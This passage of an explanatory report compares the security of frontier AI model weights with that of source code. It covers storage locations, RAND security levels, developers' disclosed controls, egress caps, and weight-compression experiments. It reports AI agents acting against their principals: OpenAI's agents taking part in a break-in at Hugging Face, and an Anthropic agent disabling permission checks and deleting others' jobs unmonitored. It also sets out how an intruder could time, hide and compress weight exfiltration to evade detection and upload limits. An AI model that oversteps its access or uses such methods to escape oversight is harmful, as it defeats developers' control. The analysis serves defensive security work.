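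Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert the day before about their activity inside OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate. Some of the monitoring worked, but people misjudged what it found. An alarm for large transfers of weights would fail in the same way if the staff who received it mistook the transfer for ordinary research.

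### Have intruders stolen a leading developer's closed weights?

As of early December 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have confirmed that intruders stole the weights of a closed model (one whose weights it keeps private). A little-noticed confirmation could exist, and smaller AI companies may have lost weights in break-ins that drew little attention outside the field.

Meta and Mistral had given outsiders copies of LLaMA and Miqu before the models leaked, so those leaks do not count as thefts of this kind. Distillation does not count either, because it does not involve taking the weights.

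Reports of a "breached" or "leaked" model can also refer to something other than its weights. Hart (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, wrote that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly, had apparently fallen into the wrong hands. Such a breach may mean only that outsiders were able to use the model, in which case the developer can cut them off. It cannot do that to someone who has the weights. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, an article on the investment website Value The Markets, describes a menu in Codex that briefly let customers use unreleased OpenAI models without exposing their weights. It also reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source code files for about three hours.

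A theft may have happened even though none has been confirmed. A developer might not notice one. F5's intruders went undetected for more than a year and a half, if Bloomberg's sources are right, and OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing on its own systems. A developer that did notice a theft might not report it, just as OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the forum breach.

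Whether a theft of model weights would become public depends on the thief. LLaMA and Miqu became public because the people who leaked them posted them online, and a criminal group that stole a leading model might do the same, or threaten to do so for money. Lapsus$ announced its theft from Microsoft. The lack of any such announcement about a leading developer's closed weights is some reason to think that criminals have not stolen them, or at least not often.

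A state that stole a model would have little reason to reveal the theft. It could run and study the model on its own computers, and the developer might never find out. The lack of a public case is therefore weak evidence that no state has stolen a model.

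## Where copies are kept and who can reach them

There is no confirmed theft of a leading developer's closed weights to examine, so the next best guide is how developers store them. A thief needs only one copy, so it matters where every copy is, what else happens on the machine that holds it, and which people and programs can open it. Two RAND studies cover this in detail, a 2024 study of weights and a 2026 study of algorithmic insights. The first excludes source code, and the second covers it only as one of the places where a company's insights end up.

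### RAND's two studies

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts. More than half had worked at frontier AI companies, including 14 who were senior staff at the time and four who had worked there before. Six others were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, and two were experts on insider threats.

The study lists 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could reach and steal weights. For each one, RAND looked for a real attack that had used it. If it found none, it kept the method when several experts testified to secret cases, or when most of the experts who commented thought a new method was likely to work. The experts also corrected draft scores for how feasible each method was, but most commented on only a minority of the methods, so some scores received much less scrutiny than others.

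The 2026 study had 20 participants. Ten met in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed separately. They judged what each class of attacker could do and how well each level of protection would withstand attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compared the two sets of judgments and adjusted the levels that were too weak or too strong. They also asked attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for corrections.

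The catalogue has 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including drawing information out of employees in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder at a screen, and recruiting or exploiting former employees. These methods work for insights because people can remember and repeat them, which they can't do with a trillion weights.

Weights are files in known places, and a company can confine them to servers and let people use them through interfaces that do not allow copying. Insights are on researchers' hard drives, in documents and chat messages, and in the heads of people who may later change jobs. RAND similarly argues that weights are easier to protect than a model's architecture, because an architecture is small enough for one engineer to remember and many more people need to know it.

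This led to two methods of defence. The 2024 study sets out protections for weights in five environments. To protect insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people or machines have all of it. They do not attempt to set out protections for each environment. They treat compartmentalisation as an addition to protecting the weights, which can reveal some insights.

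The second study used the first one's framework, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Its participants agreed on basic precautions and the importance of insiders, but disagreed about expensive physical defences, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio emissions. Those with a background in intelligence mostly thought these defences essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

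### Weights, from training to the customer

The table follows weights through RAND's five environments. The second and third columns describe common arrangements, which vary between companies.

| Environment | Copies of the weights | Who or what needs to read the files |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The current version in the memory of thousands of chips; checkpoints in nearby memory and in remote storage | Training software, and the engineers who keep the run going |
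| Research | Checkpoints that researchers copy for tests, comparisons and further training | Research software, some researchers, and AI agents working for them |
| Internal deployment | Inference servers for the company's own staff | The program that runs the model, and its operators |
| Public API deployment | Inference servers in the developer's own data centres or those of cloud companies | The program that runs the model, and its operators |
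| On-premises deployment | Servers at a customer's or partner's site | The program that runs the model, and possibly the customer's administrators |

Training produces many copies of the weights, but few people have a reason to open them. A company can give the training software its own account and refuse access to almost everyone else. Checkpoints from late in a run may be nearly as valuable as the finished model, so the company has to either delete old ones or guard them equally well.

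Research copies are harder to keep track of. Researchers may keep several versions of a model to compare, such as last month's and today's, and may leave them in storage when the experiment ends. RAND's catalogue of attack vectors includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", and the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in its July 2026 lockdown was one such copy. An intruder could have targeted that checkpoint instead of the best-protected copy if it was easier to reach.

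Customers' programs send requests to inference servers through an application programming interface (API). A popular model may run in the data centres of several cloud companies, each with its own staff, hardware and security practices. Internal servers may hold a newer, stronger model that customers cannot use yet.

Limiting who can use a product does not necessarily limit where its weights are kept. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is open only to invited organisations because it can attack computer systems. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, explains that Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, which is generally available and has more filters. The filters are separate from the weights, so someone who copied the weights from a Fable 5 server would also have Mythos 5.

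Copies kept at customers' sites depend on the customers' security. An employee of one early Mistral customer, for example, leaked the model later known as Miqu. A developer can install its own locked-down servers in a customer's building, but the customer still controls access to the building and often the network. The simplest way to protect the models a developer most wants to keep from being stolen is not to offer them for use at customers' sites.

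### Using a model without copying its weights

Most people who work with a model do not need what RAND calls "flexible read access to the full weights", the ability to open the files and copy any part of them. A copy-resistant interface allows a fixed set of operations and blocks all others, including requests for the files.

The same approach can serve many researchers. Someone who wants to train a model further, or measure what happens inside it, can send a job to a server that already holds the weights. The server runs the job and returns the result, and it can block any output large enough to contain a substantial part of the model. But researchers will want to do things that the interface's designers did not foresee, and every exception made for them creates another way to reach the weights.

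An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 shows the difference between using a model and copying it. Contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets a program use Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, they had access to models including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable. They took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. However, nothing in the published accounts suggests that the contractors tried to get the weights, so the incident was a mild test of how well the interface protects them.

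The people who maintain an inference server can usually bypass its interface and inspect its memory and disks, and so can an intruder who takes over their accounts. A company can encrypt the weights on disk and when it sends them between machines. But a chip has to compute with the unencrypted numbers, so an ordinary server decrypts the weights when it loads them, and they stay readable in its memory while the model runs, which for a busy service is all day.

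Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor keeps the decrypted data in a protected area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators, cannot read. A separate service holds the key to the weights and releases it only after the hardware has supplied cryptographic proof that it is genuine and is running approved software. If this works, a stolen administrator's password or a job at the cloud company is no longer enough to copy the model.

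That would remove many access paths, but not all. The approved software may contain a flaw that lets an attacker read the weights from inside the protected area, and the hardware may have flaws too. The catalogue in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues includes attacks on hardware security and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secret data from physical effects such as a chip's power use. Such attacks generally require more skill than logging in with a stolen password, so confidential computing is more useful against criminals than against the strongest states.

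Source code has no real counterpart to either defence. Any interface for programmers has to display the code. Encrypting a laptop's disk protects the code if someone steals the laptop while it is switched off, but not against an intruder who takes it over while its owner is working.

### Code, from the laptop to the product

The central repository is the obvious place to steal source code from, but developers also keep clones on machines they use for email and web browsing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that AI researchers may work at home, in shared offices and at conferences, where it is easier to steal a laptop or read its screen. Cloud workspaces like Google's avoid most of these local clones.

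Code also passes through systems that few people think of as storage, such as the build system, which combines source code with components from outside the company to make the finished product. The build system has to read all of this code, and it usually runs unattended. An intruder there can steal the code and may also be able to alter what customers receive. For AI developers' most sensitive software, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend builds that give exactly the same result each time, so that a second build can reveal tampering.

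Before a code change takes effect, colleagues usually read it in a code-review tool. The tool holds the proposed code and the discussion about it, which may explain why a method works or point out an unfixed weakness. For a thief interested in insights, a page of these comments could be more useful than thousands of lines of code. A company can limit who sees a review, but reviews catch mistakes partly because several people read the code.

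AI coding agents are the newest way to get into a company's codebase. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's main repository through an employee's coding agent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a risk that involves no intruder. A company may divide its research so that each team sees only its own part, then give everyone an assistant that has read the entire codebase. The assistant could then reveal one team's secret to an employee of another who asks an innocent question. At the top two of their five levels of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban code assistants that do not run locally, which would be a drastic change for engineers who use one all day.

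Agents can also create new ways to reach weights. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with "very sensitive resources". Neither the company's logs nor its automated monitoring covered that employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

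The account does not identify the sensitive resources, so they may not have included weights. But deleting other people's work attracts more attention than reading a file, so if an agent in the same position had only copied something, the company might have had no reason to investigate.

### How many copies are there?

No leading developer publishes the number of copies of its weights, but an invented example gives an idea of the scale. Suppose a company uses 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, to serve one model, and each working copy needs eight of them:

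10,000 accelerators ÷ 8 accelerators per copy = 1,250 live copies

Each chip holds about an eighth of the weights. For a model the size of the 805 GB checkpoint in the *FlashBoot* tests, that would be about 100 GB per chip and a million gigabytes across the service. An intruder would need the contents of all eight chips to get a complete model, but the eight are often in the same server. The company would also keep checkpoints and research copies.

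Now suppose that the company has 1,250 engineers and each has one clone of its code. It has as many clones as live copies of the model, but the two sets of copies do not carry the same risk. If an intruder has a probability *p* of breaking into any one laptop in a year, and the laptops are independent of each other, the chance of losing at least one of *n* clones is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 0.1 per cent and 1,250 laptops, the company has about a 71 per cent chance of losing at least one clone within the year, even though each laptop is fairly safe. Each engineer it hires raises that chance slightly.

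The inference servers, by contrast, are nearly identical. They run the same few programs, accept requests through the same interface and are managed by the same administrators, so their defences tend to fail together. If those shared defences have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the company's risk stays close to 0.1 per cent whether it has ten servers or 1,250. A failure could expose every copy at once, but because a thief needs only one, that is hardly worse than exposing a single copy.

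The risk grows when the company keeps copies in a new place with separate defences. If it uses three cloud providers, each with the same 0.1 per cent chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails rises to about 0.3 per cent. Adding one provider, a research cluster with looser rules or a server at a customer's site can therefore raise the risk more than adding a thousand servers at an existing provider.

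These percentages are made up, and the example is simplified. Laptops share login systems and management software, so one failure can expose many of them. Servers also have individual weaknesses, such as a wrong setting on one machine or a technician with access to one room. Still, exposure depends more on how many separately defended places hold a copy, and how well each is defended, than on the number of copies. Counting copies alone would make weights look about as exposed as code.

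### What AI developers disclose

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. An appendix on weight security lists ten controls, according to ai.rud.is. The table groups them by the stage of a theft that each mainly makes harder.

| Stage | Controls |
|---|---|
| Entering | Physical security keys for logging in; approval of individual devices; fresh authentication every hour for powerful cloud accounts; refusal of privileged operations from unapproved network locations |
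| Moving towards the weights | Separate network segments; a list of the only programs allowed to run |
| Collecting the weights | Approval by two people for access to weights; restrictions on cloud storage locations |
| Taking the weights out | Egress limits, which cap how much data may leave in a given time |
| All stages | Central monitoring for unusual activity |

Software companies could use most of these controls to protect their source code, and many do, but two of the controls suit weights much better. Egress limits work because weight files are so large that a cap makes them slow to remove, whereas a useful piece of code may be smaller than a photograph. Requiring two people to approve access is tolerable for weights because hardly anyone needs to open them directly. Developers work in the source code all the time, so requiring a second approval whenever they opened it would greatly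 slow development.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the controls work. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed those caveats from the public version, which does not identify the six. Secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but it leaves the public knowing the names of the controls without details such as the size of the egress limit or which staff are exempt.

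The report gives more detail about the purpose of the controls, which is to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The controls are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who combine several previously unknown flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that standard.

It also expects the task to become harder, for three reasons. New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, which adds places to attack. AI models are improving faster than defences, so attackers who use them become more capable. And the company is making its models harder to misuse in other ways, by checking customers more strictly and obstructing distillation, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. The third reason has no obvious parallel in the source code cases.

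In 2024, OpenAI described some similar measures for its research systems, including requiring more than one person to approve access to stored weights and restricting where outgoing traffic can go. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead uses RAND's levels to recommend how much security a model should have once it acquires particular dangerous abilities. These recommendations show what Google considers adequate, but not what protection its models have today.

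### The Financial Times report on OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below RAND's security level 3, which should stop criminal groups but not leading state agencies. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest retelling of the newspaper's report.

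Several outlets repeated the story within a day, but it remains a single report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also places both companies "at or just below" level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) uses "at or below" in the text, but the summary above it puts both companies below the level. All three articles credit the Financial Times, and Reuters said it could not verify the report.

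The report's one named source for the rating is Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it, but she did not give a level in the published quotations.

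Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because an outsider can learn a lot from a company's publications, known incidents and former employees, but can't learn which accounts can currently open a particular storage folder. Actual protection could be higher than the reviewers thought, or lower if the company has forgotten about some copies.

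Still, Anthropic agrees that it is below level 4, since its own report puts the most capable state attackers out of scope. The only remaining dispute is whether it fully reaches level 3. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because RAND included insiders at that level, up to senior members of a research team, and Anthropic's published scope excludes sophisticated insiders.

Other assessments give similar ratings. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online essay, rates security at frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to level 3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most of them at level 2 or 3. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use RAND's scale and may rely on much the same public information as other assessments. Still, no developer appears to have claimed that it could reliably stop a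 leading state.

### Can a developer keep weights from a determined state?

RAND called weights a "more tractable point of intervention" than a model's architecture or training data. Critics reply that a company cannot protect constantly used weights from a determined state. A company can lock a rarely used secret in a vault, but a commercial model's weights have to be in working memory, on machines connected to the outside world, whenever a customer might send a request. A state can spend years searching those machines for unknown flaws, recruit someone who maintains them, or tamper with the hardware before delivery.

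RAND had already allowed for part of this objection. Its two main technical assumptions about frontier models were that they are very large and that they must be available online almost all the time. Their size helps the defender, but RAND noted that the need for constant availability limits how far a commercial developer can isolate a model.

Some critics are also less absolute than the objection suggests. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that level 5 could take five years of research and enormous investment, and doubts that companies have enough reason to pay for it, but considers the problem solvable if governments and companies work together. Mehta reports that Rosen likewise wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the developers.

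The two positions are mostly compatible, because "more tractable" is a comparison. Weights can be easier to protect than source code and still not be safe from a leading state's top operations. The difference matters most in practice against weaker attackers. A criminal group that could get into one of a thousand laptops may have no way into a well-run inference service, whereas a state that prioritized stealing both source code and weights might succeed.

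Stronger protection would also have different drawbacks for each target. For the two companies in the Financial Times report, Rosen recommends isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access, all of which could slow their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting insights to hurt productivity more than protecting weights, because the restrictions have to cover conversations, travel and working from home. But insights are easier to isolate in one respect, because researchers could develop a new training method on machines with no outside connection, while a model on such machines could not serve customers over the internet.

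As a compromise, a developer could keep its strongest model on isolated machines and sell access to a weaker one. A thief who broke into the public service would then get only the weaker model. But if the developer wanted to use the strongest model in its own research, its researchers would have to work on the isolated machines.

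## Size and transfer time

An intruder who takes over an inference server still has to get the weights out. How long that takes depends on the size of the files and the speed of the connection. Size is the most obvious difference between weights and source code.

### From parameters to file size

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns, so for practical purposes its parameter count is its number of weights. Computers store each weight in a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte:

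file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of an open model. According to the company's page, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores its weights in a 4-bit format. At exactly 4 bits each, the weights would take up 1.4 TB. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the published files as 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Such files are usually slightly larger than the nominal format implies, because they also store scaling factors for groups of weights, and developers often keep some parts of a model at higher precision.

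At 16 bits per parameter, the same model would take up 5.6 TB. A thief would probably gain little from the larger version, since Moonshot AI adapted the model to 4-bit weights in post-training.

In the table, the last column is the published size divided by the parameter count.

| Model | Parameters | Published size | Average bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 959 GB | 7.7 |
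| Largest model in the *FlashBoot* tests | 1.6 trillion | 805 GB | 4.0 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 4.5 |

Willison (2025) gives the figure for Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot AI model, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*. Kimi K2's files are larger than those of the *FlashBoot* model, which has 60 per cent more parameters, so a parameter count is a poor guide to transfer time unless the precision is also known.

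### Moving a model and moving code

A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB. This is a realistic size, since Kimi K2 is close to it and Mistral released the weights of another trillion-parameter model in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The comparison here is with a theft of 40 GB of source code. Google, Microsoft and F5 did not say how much data they lost, so 40 GB is an assumption. It is a generous one, because that much plain text would fill tens of thousands of novels.

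| Speed of the outgoing connection | Model (1 TB) | Code (40 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 53 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 3.7 days |

The model is 25 times as large as the source code, so it takes 25 times as long to transfer at the same speed. At 10 Gbit/s, which is not unusual for a data centre, the difference hardly matters. Even the model takes only thirteen minutes, which may be too short for someone to read an alert, decide that it is serious and cut the connection. At 1 Mbit/s, the code takes less than a working week, while the model takes three months.

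Size therefore protects weights only where the company caps outgoing data or watches it closely enough to respond in time. On a fast, unmonitored connection, a terabyte of weights is about as easy to steal as a folder of code.

### The chance of finishing unnoticed

Suppose the company has the same chance *p* of catching the intruder on each day of the transfer. To complete a transfer that lasts *T* days, the intruder has to escape notice on every one of them. The chance of that is:

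(1 − *p*)^*T*

If the daily chance of detection, *p*, is 1 per cent and the transfer speed is 1 Mbit/s, the intruder has about a 39 per cent chance of getting the whole model out and a 96 per cent chance of getting the code out. To lower the chance of losing the code to 39 per cent, the company would need to raise *p* to about 22 per cent.

The result depends heavily on *p*. If monitoring is so weak that *p* is only 0.1 per cent, the model thief succeeds 91 per cent of the time, even at 1 Mbit/s. If *p* is 5 per cent, the model thief almost always fails, but the code thief still succeeds about 83 per cent of the time.

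*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* extends this calculation to an intruder who can send weights out only by hiding them in a service's normal replies to users. The time needed is:

*T* = (*M* × *c*) ÷ (*E* × *N* × *s*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | Days needed to get the whole model out | Calculated from the other values |
| *M* | Size of the model in bits, before compression | 28.8 trillion (1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits) |
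| *c* | Fraction of the size that remains after compression | 1/32 |
| *E* | Bits that the service sends to an average user each day | 240,000 for text alone, about ten pages |
| *N* | User accounts under the intruder's control on a given day | Up to 200,000 of an assumed 100 million users |
| *s* | Share of the output that can carry hidden data | Up to 0.1 |

The formula works only if *c*, which the paper calls the compression ratio, is the fraction of the model's size that remains after compression. People often use "compression ratio" for figures such as "32 times", but the formula multiplies by *c*, so entering 32 would imply that a compressed model takes longer to steal than the original.

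With the highest values of *N* and *s*, the intruder gets 600 MB out per day, so the compressed model, at about 113 GB, takes 188 days. With the paper's *p* of 0.1 per cent, the chance of success is about 83 per cent. Without compression, the transfer would take more than 16 years and almost certainly fail. But a *c* of 1/32 is extreme, and whether a model still works after that much compression has to be tested.

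The kind of output affects transfer time even more than compression does. If the average user also receives one image a day, the compressed model takes 3.7 days to transfer. Half an hour of audio per user reduces this to about four and a half hours, and half an hour of video reduces it to seven minutes. The paper therefore suggests separating the language model's servers from the systems that produce images, sound and video, so that the servers holding its weights need to send out only text.

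These times come from rough estimates that favour the intruder. With 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000, every transfer would take 100 times as long, and the text-only theft would take about 50 years.

### A cap on uploads

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) proposed capping the total data that leaves a developer's inference servers. If the cap were low enough, even an intruder in full control of the servers could not get the weights out over the network. Anthropic uses egress limits and makes the same point in *Activating ASL3 protections*, which describes turning the size of weights into a "security advantage".

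The cap is attractive because it works however the intruder got in. As Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB through its network. In the example above, 10 GB is 1 per cent of the model but a quarter of the code, and a code thief could pick the most useful quarter.

The company can't set the cap below what its customers need, but Greenblatt argued that this amount would be manageable for a developer's best model. Efficient training uses roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A company that expected to run a model on vastly more text than it used in training would usually do better to shift some of the money from running that model to training a stronger one. Greenblatt therefore expected the text processed in use to be at most 10 or 100 times the training text. Much of it would also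 come from customers and would not have to be sent back out.

The proposal divides the service between two data centres. The inner one holds the weights, generates the replies and compresses them. The outer one decompresses the replies with the help of a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, and sends them to customers. Rejected drafts and reasoning that customers don't need to see stay in the inner centre. Researchers who use the model heavily would work in a third area with its own cap, because their test results and logs could otherwise take up much of the allowance.

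Greenblatt imagined a future model writing a short book for every person on earth. With optimistic compression, the books would total 10 TB, a tenth of the 100 TB Greenblatt assumed for the model. Published models are still much smaller than 100 TB. Kimi K3 is less than a sixth of the size of the books, so a lifetime cap on its outgoing data that left room for the books would also let a thief copy out all its weights.

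Greenblatt, who claimed no expertise in security, gave about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to use physical methods, and about a 60 per cent chance that the limits would at least be a useful line of defence.

### How much text does a popular service send?

The main objection to capping outbound data is that a busy service may send out enough text each day to roughly equal the size of a model. Rinberg (2026) estimated in *Text compression can help secure model weights* that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text per day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 TB. On those figures, a cap high enough to let every reply through would delay a thief by only about a day. A terabyte per day is an average of 93 Mbit/s, close to the middle row of the transfer table.

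The estimate starts from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg counts 2 bytes per token, treats half the tokens as output and assumes that OpenAI produces four times as much output. A trillion tokens at 2 bytes each come to 2 TB, not the 500 GB Rinberg gives, so the same assumptions yield 4 TB of output per day for OpenAI. A commenter on the post thought that only a tenth of tokens were output, which would lower the total to 0.8 TB.

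The same commenter separately estimated, mainly from figures for Google, that a data centre outputs 1 to 10 TB per day. The commenter gave the same range for the size of a frontier model, noting that Anthropic had written of "multi-terabyte model weights". These figures are all imprecise, but they put daily output and model size within about a factor of ten of each other.

This objection does not necessarily contradict Greenblatt's argument, because it counts the text from all of a company's models together, while Greenblatt considered only a developer's most capable model. Greenblatt accepted that cheaper, heavily used models produce far more text for their size. A company could put a tighter cap on the servers that run its best model, as long as few customers used that model.

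One reply to this objection is that an intruder can't take all the outgoing traffic unnoticed. Another commenter pointed out that using the full terabyte would mean stopping every reply from reaching customers for a day. Using a tenth of the traffic would take ten days, and using a hundredth would take 100. Even then, the intruder would have to generate a lot of fake traffic or tamper with replies that real customers read, and Greenblatt thought both would be hard to keep up unnoticed. In the text-only case in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, the service sends its users 3 TB per day, and the intruder can use only one five-thousandth of it.

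This reply is persuasive if the company does more than enforce the cap. A cap has to leave room for busy periods, and an intruder could use the spare capacity without delaying customers. If a service sends 1 TB per day under a cap of 1.5 TB, an intruder could use the remaining 0.5 TB per day to copy out a 1 TB model in two days. To prevent this, the company has to compare the data leaving its servers with the responses it meant to send, and ideally check those responses for hidden data.

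Rinberg sees the cap mainly as a way to gain time. It can make a theft last days or weeks instead of ending before anyone could react, which gives the company a chance to detect and respond to it. Compressing replies would allow a tighter cap and gain more time, because text compresses much more easily than weights do.

Some weights are too small for a cap on outbound data to protect. A company may adapt a public model with a LoRA, a small set of additional weights trained for its own purposes. Rinberg puts a typical LoRA at 10 to 200 MB and the output of a team of about 20 AI safety researchers at around 0.7 GB per day. If outbound data were capped at that daily amount, a thief could copy out the LoRA in between 20 minutes and several hours. The public model is free to download, and the LoRA, which is the valuable part, is no harder to move than source code.

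### Testing the assumptions

A fixed *p* makes fast transfers look too safe for the thief. With *p* at 1 per cent per day, the formula gives an intruder a 99 per cent chance of stealing the 1 TB model at 100 Mbit/s, because the transfer takes less than a day. But a faster transfer is probably easier to notice, which the formula leaves out. If the daily risk rose in proportion to speed, a transfer ten times as fast would take a tenth of the days at ten times the daily risk, and the chance of success would stay near 39 per cent.

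The formula also assumes that each day brings an independent chance of catching the intruder, but monitoring that misses a transfer on the first day may miss it for the same reason on the ninetieth. Suppose half of all intruders find an unmonitored channel, while the other half face a 2 per cent daily risk of detection. The average daily risk at the start is still 1 per cent, but the chance of stealing the model at 1 Mbit/s rises from 39 to 58 per cent. The chance of stealing the code stays at 96 per cent because that transfer is so short. The simple formula therefore underestimates the risk to weights when monitoring has blind spots.

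Detecting a transfer does not by itself stop it. Staff can misjudge an alert, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in, and at 100 Mbit/s a thief would need only a day to copy the whole model.

A cap also has to apply to the combined outgoing traffic of all the servers. If each of the 1,250 live copies in the earlier example could send out 1 Mbit/s, an intruder who controlled all of them could take a different part of the model from each and finish in under two hours. Copies in research storage, at another cloud provider or on a customer's premises have their own connections, so a strict cap around the main service doesn't protect them.

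The intruder may not need to move the weights. Greenblatt noted that someone who had taken over the servers could run the model there without the usual monitoring. The intruder could do serious harm this way, but only until the company regained control.

Carrying the weights out on a drive avoids the network limit. A pocket-sized drive can hold 1 TB, and at 1 GB per second it would fill in about 17 minutes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* does not cover this case. Greenblatt suggested guarding against physical theft with a single entrance to the data centre, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups and watch each other. These measures would be expensive, but they would force a thief to get a person or a device inside a guarded building, which most criminal groups would find much harder than working from abroad. A state that had already recruited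 a technician might still prefer using a drive to spending 93 days sending the weights over a slow connection.

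## Experiments on shrinking weights and on detecting them in outgoing data

A thief can shorten a transfer by compressing the data first, which helps a thief of weights more than a thief of code. Source code must be restored exactly, because one wrong character can stop a program from working. Ordinary compression software such as gzip can do this, and gzip shrinks most text to about a third of its size, according to Rinberg and colleagues. Weights are harder to compress exactly, but a model can still work when its weights are less precise, as Miqu did. The thief can also repair the damaged model with a little more training.

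Developers already quantize models to make them cheaper to run, and existing methods keep most of the quality at about a quarter of the original size. Going much further is difficult because the compressed model has to answer every request quickly, whereas a thief only needs to unpack the model once and can use a lot of computing power to do it. Brown and Mazeika pointed out this difference in a 2024 workshop paper, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, and reported up to 16-fold compression. A longer version followed in 2026.

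### Compressing a model and repairing it

In the longer study, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, the researchers replaced small groups of weights with the closest entries in a short shared list. They then rebuilt the model from the list and trained it on ordinary text and instruction-following examples. Their main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, and one billion tokens of repair training, about 0.01 per cent of the 7 trillion tokens in the model's original training. For the larger Qwen2-7B, they used only 50 million tokens.

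The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, on which random guessing would score about 25 per cent. AQLM is a leading quantization method for models that have to run in compressed form.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Score after compression and repair | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (uncompressed: 56.5) | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
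| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B (uncompressed: 70.5) | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

At 1.15 bits per parameter, Qwen2-1.5B scored only 1.6 percentage points below the original. The researchers call this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. With AQLM, the model scored no better than chance at that size. As a control, the researchers gave the same repair training to a network with random weights, which scored 25.6. The compressed model's correct answers therefore did not come from the repair training, and most of the original model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

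The damage was greater on the study's other measure of quality, how well a model predicts ordinary web text. At 1.15 bits, the repaired model typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original. The researchers did not test programming or other long tasks, which are a large part of what makes a frontier model worth stealing.

The result for Qwen2-7B is weaker. The researchers stress that their method beat AQLM by 14.5 points at 1.5 bits, but the model still scored 22 points below its uncompressed version. At 3 bits, the model lost 5 points and the method did no better than AQLM. Qwen2-7B may be harder to compress, or it may have needed more repair training, since it received only a twentieth as much as the smaller model.

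### From small models to frontier models

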